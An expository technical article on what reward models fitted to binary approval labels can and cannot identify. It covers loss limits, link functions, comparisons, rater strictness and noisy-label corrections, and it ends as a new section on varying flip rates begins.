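# Reward models learned from binary human approval labels: what the labels can and cannot identify

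## What an approval label is and how a reward model is fitted to it

A user asks a chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt, reads the answer and presses thumbs-up. The thumbs-up is an approval label, which is +1 if a person approves of a single output of an AI system and −1 if they disapprove (some datasets use 1 and 0). Developers collect many such labels and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives any output a numerical score, including outputs that nobody has labelled. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

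The procedure belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. A programmer usually writes the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. RLHF replaces the handwritten reward with a reward model learned from people's judgments. The policy learns about those judgments only through the reward model, so mistakes in the model carry over into the policy's training, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM*.

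### From the button to the policy

The thumbs-up becomes a record of the prompt, the answer and the label. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to an open-source training library, lists this format as "unpaired preference". Its sample record has the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue." and the label True. The library's standard reward-model trainer requires pairs of chosen and rejected completions, so it can't use these records. They go instead to two experimental trainers that adjust the policy directly, without fitting a reward model.

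*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in a working product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart. Each record contains up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 if the user left a heart or a 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so the team built a set of one million records in which 10% had one. A 0 can come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who never leaves hearts.

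The next step is a classifier. Developers usually start from a trained language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes this layer as a linear function of the model's internal state at the end of the answer. Han and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. For each record the classifier computes a score, and a loss function measures how far the score lies from the label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make the average loss small. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) writes the quantity as

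L(θ) = average over all records of ℓ(score, label),

where ℓ is usually the squared error or the cross-entropy. Lambert adds that most developers go through the data only once, because further passes make a reward model overfit, that is, fit accidents of the particular records.

The classifier is now the reward model, and it can score answers as fast as the policy writes them. In the simplest kind of update, the policy samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and training changes the probability of that answer in proportion to the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on a text, except that each generated answer is weighted by its reward. An answer with reward 0.6 therefore has three times the weight of an answer with reward 0.2, and a negative reward lowers an answer's probability.

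Production systems are more complicated. Han and colleagues had the policy write four candidate answers per prompt, then trained it on the one they selected by score. They also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the reward model for hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

A reward model is only reliable near the kind of text that people labelled. Left to itself, a policy can move towards strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and penalise the trained policy for departing from it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the reward for an answer y to a prompt x becomes

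r(x, y) − β · [log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π the trained policy, π_ref the reference policy, and β a number the developer picks. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as probable as under the reference policy. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty takes 0.23 off that answer's reward. Whether 0.23 is a lot depends on the scale of the scores, which the loss function sets.

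### The two losses and what they converge to

Call the probability that an answer receives +1 from the people who label it its approval rate, p. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier gives the answer a score s, the average squared error for that answer is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(−1 − s)².

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 2p − 1, the average label. If 80 of 100 people approve, the average of eighty +1s and twenty −1s is 0.6. With labels of 1 and 0, the same loss gives s = p, here 0.8, which is the same information on a different scale.

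Cross-entropy, which statisticians call logistic loss in this setting, first turns the score into a probability through the logistic curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then charges the classifier the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that actually came. The average charge is

−p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(s)),

and its derivative is σ(s) − p. The minimum therefore lies where σ(s) = p, which means s = log(p/(1 − p)). That quantity is the log-odds of approval. For 80 approvals in 100 it is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.386. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, list both limits side by side for +1/−1 labels.

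| Approval rate | Score under squared error | Score under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −1.386 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.386 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.595 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.907 |

Both columns rank answers in the same order and cross zero where half the labellers approve, but they space the scores differently. Under squared error, a rise in approval from 50% to 80% adds 0.6 to the score, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.018. Under cross-entropy, the first rise adds 1.386 and the second adds 2.3. The training loss alone does not determine which reward the policy receives, because a developer who trains with cross-entropy can still convert the score back with the logistic function and use the estimated probability as the reward. Han and colleagues built their model to estimate such a probability, that of a heart.

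Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10%, as Han and colleagues did, multiplies every answer's odds of a heart by about 111, provided that the records kept are drawn at random from those with hearts and, separately, from those without. Every log-odds score therefore rises by about 4.7, and the gaps between answers' scores stay the same. The gaps between estimated probabilities change, because the amount each probability rises depends on its starting value.

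These limits hold only if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true approval rates and there are enough labels. Mey and Loog prove that, for losses including cross-entropy, minimising the loss recovers the true rates if and only if the classifier is flexible enough. They also show how squared error can fail without that flexibility. For example, if inputs at −1, 0 and 3 on a line have true approval rates of 0, 1/3 and 1, the straight line that best fits them by squared error gives rates of about 0.04, 0.28 and slightly more than 1. Capping the third rate at 1 leaves the other two wrong, and more labels do not correct them. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a straight line, so this failure matters less for them, though nobody can check the flexibility condition directly in a real product.

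### Comparison labels and the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models for language models learn from comparison labels rather than approval labels. A comparison label records which of two answers a person judged better. Developers turn these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If answer 1 scores 1.386 higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 80%.

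The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Cross-entropy on approval labels uses the same formula with the second score fixed at 0. The person labeling an answer compares it with some standard in their own head. Kaufmann and colleagues, who call approval and disapproval of a single output "critique", consider it a drawback that, without a second output in view, the person is responsible for staying consistent.

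The formula also involves assumptions about people. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that produces it: each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences are Gaussian instead, the same reasoning gives a different curve. Sun and colleagues also argue that Bradley-Terry isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, which ordinary binary classifiers can also do. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because that training balances the size of each gain in score against the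 penalty.

### Why developers use approval labels

Approval labels are easy to collect because a person judges one output at a time, with no second output needed for comparison. Pan and colleagues observe that comparisons are hard to collect in real products because users must stop and weigh several answers, whereas clicks and likes come from normal use. The labels have three main sources. The first is people who train robots and game-playing agents, who have given labels while watching the agent act, in systems such as TAMER and COACH. The second is paid raters. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed raters three generated images at a time and had them mark each one good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt. Over 27,528 images, the raters marked 46.5% good and 48.5% bad and skipped the rest. The team fitted a reward function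 to these marks by squared error, with an extra term that lowers an image's score when its prompt is replaced with a different one. They chose binary marks because people would have little to dispute about prompts such as "two green dogs", and they expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended requests. The third source is product users, through buttons like Meta's heart or the thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

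### Identifiability

If 80 of 100 labels on one answer are approvals, the true approval rate could easily be between about 72% and 88%, which puts the log-odds between roughly 0.9 and 2.0. With 10,000 labels and the same share of approvals, the range for the rate shrinks to about 79% to 81%. This is ordinary sampling error. In practice most answers get one label or none, and the reward model compensates by pooling evidence from similar answers, but reducing the error still requires more data.

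If each person labels an answer only once, no amount of data can show whether people disagree about the answer or each person's response varies by chance. Suppose that in one population, 80 people in 100 firmly approve and 20 firmly disapprove. In another, all 100 feel the same mild approval, and each has an 80% chance of pressing thumbs-up on a given day. A developer who sees only the labels finds an approval rate of 80% in both cases and fits the same score, however many labels they collect.

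Something is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. The idea comes from economics, where Tjalling Koopmans, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), split inference into two steps, the first from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and the second from that distribution to the behaviour behind it. He called only the second step the "identification problem". Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, likewise separates identification, which concerns what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, from statistical inference, which concerns the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. For approval labels, the first step goes from the labels to the approval rates, and the two losses do this. The second step goes from the approval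 rates to what people value, and no loss function can do this without assumptions about how people decide which button to press.

What can be identified depends on the stated assumptions as much as on the data. If a developer can assume that every person in the example has a firm opinion, they can infer from the 80% how many people like the answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the idea to rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons. Often several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well, and the paper calls the reward partially identifiable in that case. If all of these functions lead to the same trained policy, the developer loses nothing by picking any one of them.

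A developer with a fitted score still has to ask what the score would determine with unlimited honest labels, and what it can no longer determine when people press the wrong button or don't press one at all. The developer also has to ask what the policy will do after reinforcement learning has trained it on that score.

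## What unlimited, honest labels would determine

Suppose that people label one answer at a time, that nobody presses the wrong button, and that a developer can collect as many labels as they like. The developer then knows the exact approval rate of every answer, and the remaining step is from these rates to what people value. The usual model of how a person chooses a button gives each answer y to a prompt x a quality u(x, y). It gives the person an approval threshold t(x), the quality that an answer must reach before they are more likely to approve than disapprove. Judgments also vary between people and from day to day, and a number s, the spread, measures how much. The approval rate is then

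P(+1) = F((u(x, y) − t(x))/s).

F is the link function, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 where quality equals the threshold.

Economists use the same model for many yes-or-no decisions. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, give the examples of a shopper who buys a product if it is worth more to them than its price, and an editor who accepts a paper if its quality is high enough. They stress that an analyst can learn little from such decisions alone. If 30% of shoppers refuse to buy, the analyst can infer that 30% value the product below its price but, without further assumptions, nothing else, not even the average value. A developer with approval rates is equally limited until they assume something about F, t and s.

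### A known link function

If the developer knows F, they can invert it to turn each approval rate into a value of (u − t)/s. If F is logistic, that value is the log-odds of approval, which is the score that cross-entropy training converges to. An answer with 73% approval is then one spread above the threshold, and one with 27% approval is one spread below it.

The approval rates don't determine the qualities u, the threshold t and the spread s separately. Adding 5 to every quality and to the threshold leaves every rate unchanged, and so does doubling the qualities, the threshold and the spread together. The developer can set the threshold to zero and use the spread as the unit, but then the scores depend on how consistent people are. If people's judgments became twice as consistent, s would halve and every log-odds score would double, even though nobody valued any answer more than before.

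Approval rates also cannot show that the logistic curve is the right one. Each answer has a single rate, and any increasing curve will convert it into some distance from the threshold. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, point out that the cumulative curve of any continuous probability distribution is a valid link, and that researchers still debate which one describes people best. The choice matters most for answers that almost everyone approves. If one answer has 73% approval and another has 99%, the second lies 4.6 times as far above the threshold as the first under the logistic curve, 3.8 times as far under the curve of the normal distribution, and 36 times as far under that of the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

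### An unknown link function

Suppose the developer knows only that F is increasing and that the threshold and the spread are the same for every answer. A higher approval rate still means higher quality, so the rates determine how the answers rank in quality but not how far apart their qualities are.

For example, three answers have approval rates of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Qualities of 0, 1 and 2 produce these rates if the threshold is 1, the spread is 1 and the link is logistic. Qualities of 0, 1 and 10 produce the same rates, with the same threshold and spread, if the link is logistic below the threshold and stretched by a factor of nine above it, so that F(z) = σ(z/9) for positive z. If each person has a fixed standard and approves the answers that meet it, 23% of people approve the best answer and reject the middle one in both cases. Their standards lie between 1 and 2 with the first set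 of qualities, and between 1 and 10 with the second.

Even unlimited labels cannot determine whether a policy that always gives the middle answer is better than one that flips a coin between the worst and the best, because different sets of qualities can give the same three approval rates but rank the policies differently. If the qualities are 0, 1 and 2, the coin-flip policy has an average quality of 1 and ties with the middle answer. If they are 0, 1 and 10, it averages 5 and beats the middle answer's 1. If they are 0, 9 and 10, with the threshold at 9 and the stretched part of the curve below it, the three rates are still the same, but the coin-flip policy averages 5 and loses to the middle answer's 9.

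Survey researchers have the same trouble with happiness, which people report in ordered categories such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) ask when such reports show which of two groups is happier on average. One group has the higher average under every increasing rescaling of happiness only if, at every level, the share of that group above the level is at least as large as the other group's. Bond and Lang argue that in large samples the two estimated distributions almost always cross, in which case some rescaling reverses the ranking. The approval distributions of the coin-flip and middle-answer policies also cross. Half of the coin-flip policy's answers have approval above 60%, compared with none of the middle-answer policy's. But only half of the coin-flip policy's answers have approval above 40%, compared with all of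 the middle-answer policy's.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the data and ask how much a decision could lose if the least favourable one were true. If the worst of the three answers has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the middle answer can lie anywhere between. A policy that gives the best answer loses nothing, whichever reward function is true. A developer choosing between the middle answer and a coin-flip between the best and worst can lose almost 0.5 with either choice.

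A policy that could give the best answer to every prompt would not have to trade some prompts off against others, but real training does, because a change that improves answers to some prompts makes others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 test examples while training a model directly on comparisons, and 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also prove that no training method can always find the best available model from comparisons that record only which answer won. In their example, one model removes a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first improves the total far more. The proof concerns a single developer's preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement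 between people. Approval rates with an unknown link have the same limitation, because they give the order of the answers but not the sizes of the improvements.

A developer could try to close the gap by assuming the logistic link, which converts approval rates into distances from the threshold. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose an answer is a poor measure of how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same size. The same objection applies to approvals. A correct capital city and a correct drug dose may both get 99% approval, which puts both answers 4.6 spreads above the threshold on the log-odds scale. To conclude that the answers are equally valuable, the developer has to assume that one spread represents the same amount of value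 in geography as in medicine.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs of answers and found them more tightly concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution would be. They take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise around each pair's true difference and leaves open how the true differences vary from pair to pair.

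### Answers that divide people

Some answers divide people more than others, so the spread may depend on the answer as well. If it does, approval rates no longer determine even which of two answers has the higher quality. Suppose a bland answer has quality 1 unit above the threshold with a spread of 1, and a blunt one has quality 2 units above it with a spread of 4. With a logistic link, the bland answer gets 73% approval and the blunt one gets 62%, despite its higher quality.

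The labels would still determine which side of the threshold each answer is on. The econometrician Charles Manski established this for binary choices in the 1980s, and Komarova (2026) restates the result in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*. It assumes only that, for every input, the random part of the judgment has a median of zero and a positive probability of falling just above zero and just below it. The random part may otherwise vary freely from input to input. Under these assumptions, the approval rate is above one half exactly when quality is above the threshold.

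An analyst can recover more by restricting the form of u. If quality is a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and number of errors, then knowing which side of the threshold many different answers fall on can determine the weights, up to a common factor. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) describes this approach and its limitation, which is that the analyst still can't tell how much a change in one feature would change the probability of a yes. Developers who fit a neural network to approval labels usually do so because they have no such formula for quality.

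Treating 50% approval as neutral assumes that people consider both buttons. Komarova shows how limited attention can move the neutral mark. Suppose that one person in five never considers the disapproval button and approves whatever they see, while the other four decide as the model describes. An answer exactly at the threshold then gets approval from everyone in the first group and half of the second, or 60% overall. A developer who treats 50% as neutral would give this answer a positive score.

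A second threshold separates quality from spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that people's valuations of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean u and standard deviation s, and that each answer gets two binary labels, one for each of two fixed thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for the two approval rates after conversion through the inverse normal curve. Then

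s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and u = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose 0 is the threshold for "acceptable" and 1 the threshold for "excellent". If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, the formulas give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Someone with only the "acceptable" labels would rank the first answer well above the second. A rating with three grades therefore determines considerably more than a thumbs-up, provided that the normal curve is right and that everyone means the same by each grade. Fang and colleagues tested the method with labels derived from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so their results don't show whether human raters mean the same by each grade.

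Response times provide more information, because people tend to decide faster when their valuation is far from the threshold. Benkert and colleagues prove what an analyst can infer from this. The share of people who approve within two seconds equals the share whose valuation exceeds some level above the threshold, and the share who approve within one second corresponds to a still higher level. An analyst who knew exactly how speed depends on distance could recover the whole distribution of valuations. With weaker knowledge, they could recover some of its properties, such as which of two groups has the higher mean. The method fails when speed has other causes. People choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar because the choice is simple, even though the dollar hardly matters to them. A chatbot user's response time also includes the time spent reading the answer.

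### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

People may hold answers to different prompts to different standards. Suppose an answer about chest pain gets 50% approval and a limerick gets 80%. The medical answer may be the worse piece of work, or people may simply ask more of medical answers. To see that the rates can't separate these explanations, choose any number c(x) for each prompt and replace

u(x, y) with u(x, y) + c(x), and t(x) with t(x) + c(x).

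The gap between quality and threshold stays the same for every answer, so every approval rate does too. This holds for any link function, known or unknown. A developer who finds low scores for medical prompts can't tell from the labels whether to improve the answers or to allow for stricter users.

Within a single prompt nothing changes, because all the answers share the same threshold. The rates still determine which answer is best and, with a known link, the distances between answers in units of the spread. If the spread also varies with the prompt, distances on different prompts are in different units. For example, if people agree closely about arithmetic but differ widely about jokes, an improvement that every user values equally would add more to the log-odds of approval on arithmetic prompts than on requests for jokes.

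### What comparisons determine instead

Approval labels and comparison labels meet in the logistic model. Take two answers to the same prompt and subtract their log-odds of approval:

(u(x, y₁) − t(x))/s − (u(x, y₂) − t(x))/s = (u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂))/s.

Subtracting one answer's log-odds of approval from the other's cancels the threshold and leaves the difference in scores that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Approval rates of 73% and 27% give log-odds of 1 and −1, so the difference is 2, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer the first answer 88% of the time. This prediction holds only if people are as consistent when they compare two answers as when they judge one, which has to be tested experimentally.

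Comparisons determine only these differences, so a developer can't tell from them whether the better of two answers is good. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items up to one shared constant if they link all the items together. People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't link different prompts, and each prompt has its own unknown constant. A reward model trained on comparisons still scores answers to different prompts, but their relative level depends on how the network generalises, and no label corrects it. Approval labels do give such a level, but it can be compared across prompts only if people use the same threshold for all of them.

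Comparisons have an advantage over approval labels when the link is unknown, provided the same increasing curve and spread apply to every pair. If people choose the best of three answers over the middle one more often than they choose the middle one over the worst, then the upper gap in value is larger than the lower one, and a coin-flip between the best and worst answers is better than the middle answer. Approval rates could not show this. Comparisons can even test the link, because under a given link the rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. If the first two rates are both 73%, the third would be 88% under the logistic curve and 84% under the Cauchy curve. These inferences still treat how often people choose an answer as a measure of its value, so Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the medical advice is an objection to them too.

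Comparisons also work better for answers that divide people. If Manski's zero-median assumption holds for the difference between the two judgments, a majority prefers the better answer even when the spread of judgments differs between answers.

| Assumptions | What approval rates determine | What comparison rates determine |
|---|---|---|
| Known link, one threshold, one spread | Distance of every answer from the threshold, in spreads | Distances between answers to the same prompt, in spreads |
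| Known link, threshold varies by prompt, one spread | Distance of every answer from its own prompt's threshold, in spreads | Distances between answers to the same prompt, in spreads |
| Unknown link, one threshold, one spread | Order of all answers | Order of answers to the same prompt, and which gaps are larger |
| Unknown link, threshold varies by prompt, one spread | Order of answers to the same prompt | Order of answers to the same prompt, and which gaps are larger |
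| Spread varies by answer, median of zero | Which answers lie above the threshold | Order of answers to the same prompt |

Some training methods need only the order. Zhang and Ying observe that a developer who doesn't know the link can't write down the likelihood of the comparisons, and therefore can't fit a reward model in the usual way. Their method trains the policy without a reward model. It makes a small random change to the policy, uses people's comparisons to estimate whether the changed policy does better, and moves the policy in the direction that seems better. They prove that this process approaches a policy that no small change improves.

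### Many raters

Approval rates in real datasets pool many people's labels. Suppose first that these people agree about quality and differ only in how strict they are. Half have a threshold of −2 and half a threshold of 2, and each responds along a logistic curve with a spread of 1. An answer of quality 0 gets 88% approval from the lenient half and 12% from the strict half, or 50% overall. An answer of quality 2 gets 98% and 50%, or 74% overall. The log-odds of the two overall rates differ by 1.05, but the answers differ in quality by 2. Pooling different thresholds flattens the curve, so the logistic formula underestimates the difference in quality.

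The order is still right in this example because the same mixture of people labelled both answers. If only strict people had labelled the better answer and only lenient people the worse one, the better answer would have got 50% and the worse one 88%. Random assignment of raters to answers prevents this. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) addresses the same problem in surveys, where people differ in how they turn a feeling into a reported number and may even understand the question differently. The paper's method allows such differences as long as they are unrelated to the cause under study. A paid labelling project can meet this condition by assigning raters at random, but users of a product choose their own prompts, so the people who label medical answers may differ in strictness from those who label limericks.

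People also disagree about quality itself. The approval rate then works like approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each person's label counts equally, however strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of people mildly like one answer and 40% find it harmful, while 55% find a second answer extremely useful and 45% find it slightly dull. With labels of 1 and 0, the first answer scores 0.6 and the second 0.55. If a mild reaction instead counts as 1 point and a strong one as 10, for or against, the order reverses, because the first answer averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 and the second 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 1 = 5.05. These points depend on a judgment about how one person's feelings compare with another's, and approval labels provide no evidence for or against that judgment.

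Developers can recover some of what pooling loses if they record who gave each label and have the same people label several answers. The method comes from psychological testing, where Georg Rasch modelled the chance of a correct answer as a logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), he required that a comparison between two questions not depend on which people answered them, and showed that his model meets this requirement. For approval labels, the person's leniency takes the place of ability.

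The key step is to look only at people who approved exactly one of two answers. For a person with threshold t and a spread of 1, the odds that the approved answer is the first one are

[p₁(1 − p₂)]/[p₂(1 − p₁)] = e^(u₁ − t)/e^(u₂ − t) = e^(u₁ − u₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are that person's chances of approving each answer. The threshold drops out. Among the lenient and strict people above, 88% of those who approve exactly one answer approve the better one, in both halves, and the log-odds of 88% gives back the true difference of 2. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, turn this step into a full method. They split each person's labels into random pairs, keep the pairs with one approval and one disapproval, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. No label appears in two pairs, so the resulting comparisons are independent of each other. They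 prove that the error in every answer's score shrinks about as fast as any method could achieve. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) reaches nearly the same guarantee by applying a different ranking method to the same pairs.

Yang and Ma note that the simpler method of fitting a separate threshold for each person along with the answers' scores gives wrong scores, even with unlimited people, if the number of answers stays fixed. With two answers, the best-fitting threshold for someone who approved exactly one of them lies halfway between the two scores, whatever the person's real threshold. Each score is then only half the gap from the fitted threshold, so the fit has to make the gap twice its true size to match the labels.

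All of this requires the same people to label more than one answer. Yang and Ma point out that someone who labels only one answer contributes nothing to the estimated scores, because a single approval could reflect either a good answer or a lenient rater. Recording identities would therefore help little in a product where most people give only one label.

Overlapping labels also let a developer check whether people agree about quality. Rasch tested another of his models, for mistakes in reading aloud, by grouping children by their total number of mistakes and checking that the relative difficulty of the texts was the same in every group. A developer could likewise divide raters into lenient and strict groups, score the answers within each group by the pairing method, and compare the gaps between scores. If the gaps differ by more than chance allows, the raters differ in more than strictness.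 Repeated labels from the same person on the same answer would help to separate firm opinions from chance, as long as the person didn't remember their earlier choice. If the same 40 people in every 100 consistently reject one kind of answer, overlapping labels would show that they are a group with its own view. The labels would not show how harmful these people find the answers, because someone who is slightly annoyed presses the same button as someone who is badly hurt.

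## Wrong and missing labels: which errors average out and which do not

People press the wrong button, misread the question, or approve an answer that they would reject if they checked the facts. A flip rate is the probability that a label is the opposite of what it should be. Mistakes in the two directions may not be equally common, so each answer has two flip rates. The first, μ, is the probability that a label that should be +1 comes out as −1, and the second, ν, is the probability that a label that should be −1 comes out as +1.

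Suppose that a share p of the labels on an answer should be approvals. Of these, a fraction 1 − μ come out right. Of the remaining 1 − p, a fraction ν come out as approvals by mistake. The developer therefore observes the approval rate

P(observed +1) = (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p) = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants raters to judge. A rater who approves a false answer because they sincerely enjoy it has labelled it correctly if the developer wants to know what people enjoy, but wrongly if the developer asked raters to approve only correct answers. In both cases, the true approval rate p is the rate that labels without mistakes would give.

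### Constant flip rates

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1 for every answer, the observed rate is 0.7p + 0.1, so a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.73.

| True approval rate | True log-odds | Observed approval rate | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 17.0% | −1.59 |
| 50% | 0 | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 73.0% | 0.99 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.3% | 1.34 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

The answers keep their order because the observed rate rises with the true rate whenever μ + ν is less than 1. If the sum were 1, every answer would have the same observed rate, and if it were more than 1, the order would reverse. When the sum is less than 1, constant flip rates turn one increasing link function into another, so a developer who doesn't know the link and relies only on the order can still identify that order.

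A developer who reads distances from the log-odds will underestimate every gap between two answers, and in this example the gaps at the top shrink most. The gap between 99% and 99.9% true approval falls from 2.3 to 0.04, because even an answer that everyone should approve gets only 80% observed approval, or log-odds of 1.39. A reward model fit to these labels by cross-entropy therefore gives a nearly perfect answer almost the same reward as a very good one. Under squared error, the score is 0.7 times the true score, minus 0.1, so all gaps shrink by 30%.

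The neutral mark also moves, so an answer that exactly half of the labels should approve has an observed approval rate of 45%. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves that a developer who only wants to sort answers into good and bad can correct for this by moving the cut-off from 50% to (1 − μ + ν)/2. Alternatively, the developer can weight the labels during training, here by 0.55 for approvals and 0.45 for disapprovals. In the earlier example about attention, one rater in five approves whatever they see, so μ = 0, ν = 0.2 and the cut-off is 60%.

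Flips also make each label less informative. If the difference between two observed rates is only 0.7 times the true difference, the developer needs roughly twice as many labels to detect it. If μ and ν add up to 0.8, the developer needs roughly 25 times as many. Constant flips also do not average out for every kind of classifier. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a result that even mild noise, equally common in both directions, can leave simple models such as linear ones little better than random guessing. The reward model preserves the order of the true rates only if it is flexible enough to represent the observed rates.

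### The corrected loss

A developer who knows the flip rates can recover the true approval rates during training. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss ℓ with a corrected loss that depends on the observed label:

ℓ̃(s, +1) = [(1 − ν)ℓ(s, +1) − μℓ(s, −1)]/(1 − μ − ν),

ℓ̃(s, −1) = [(1 − μ)ℓ(s, −1) − νℓ(s, +1)]/(1 − μ − ν).

A label that should be +1 is recorded as +1 with probability 1 − μ and as −1 with probability μ, so its average corrected loss is (1 − μ)ℓ̃(s, +1) + μℓ̃(s, −1). The terms with ℓ(s, −1) cancel, leaving exactly ℓ(s, +1), the loss that the correct label would have given. The same happens for labels that should be −1.

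With flip rates of 0.2 for approvals and 0.1 for disapprovals, and squared error on labels of 1 and 0, the correction has the same effect as counting each observed approval as 1.286 and each observed disapproval as −0.143. An answer with 73% observed approval then averages 0.73 × 1.286 − 0.27 × 0.143 = 0.9, which is its true approval rate.

The correction is exact only on average. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss on a single label can be negative even when the original loss is always positive. With cross-entropy and the same flip rates, the corrected loss for one observed approval is 1.286ℓ(s, +1) − 0.286ℓ(s, −1). This is about −2.9 at a score of 10 and about −29 at a score of 100, and it keeps falling as the score rises. A network that can give each training example its own score can therefore lower the total loss indefinitely by raising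 the scores of approved answers. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) connects such negative losses with severe overfitting and describes remedies that stop the estimated loss from falling below zero. Natarajan and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming a bounded loss. Their bound on the remaining error loosens as μ + ν approaches 1.

The corrected loss requires the values of μ and ν. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most methods for noisy labels need these rates, and that earlier work either assumed they were known or estimated them from clean labels, from several noisy labels per item, or with further assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the rates are known, and tune them by cross-validation in their experiments. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted, their methods classified over 88% of examples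 correctly.

Observed approval rates limit the possible flip rates. No observed rate can fall below ν or rise above 1 − μ, so an answer with 73% observed approval rules out any μ above 0.27. If the developer also knows that some answers deserve approval from everyone and others from nobody, they can read 1 − μ from the highest observed rate and ν from the lowest. Researchers call these answers anchor points. If the developer doesn't know whether any exist, a highest observed rate of 80% could mean that a fifth of deserved approvals flip, or that no answer deserves more than 80% approval.

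### Flip rates that vary between answers

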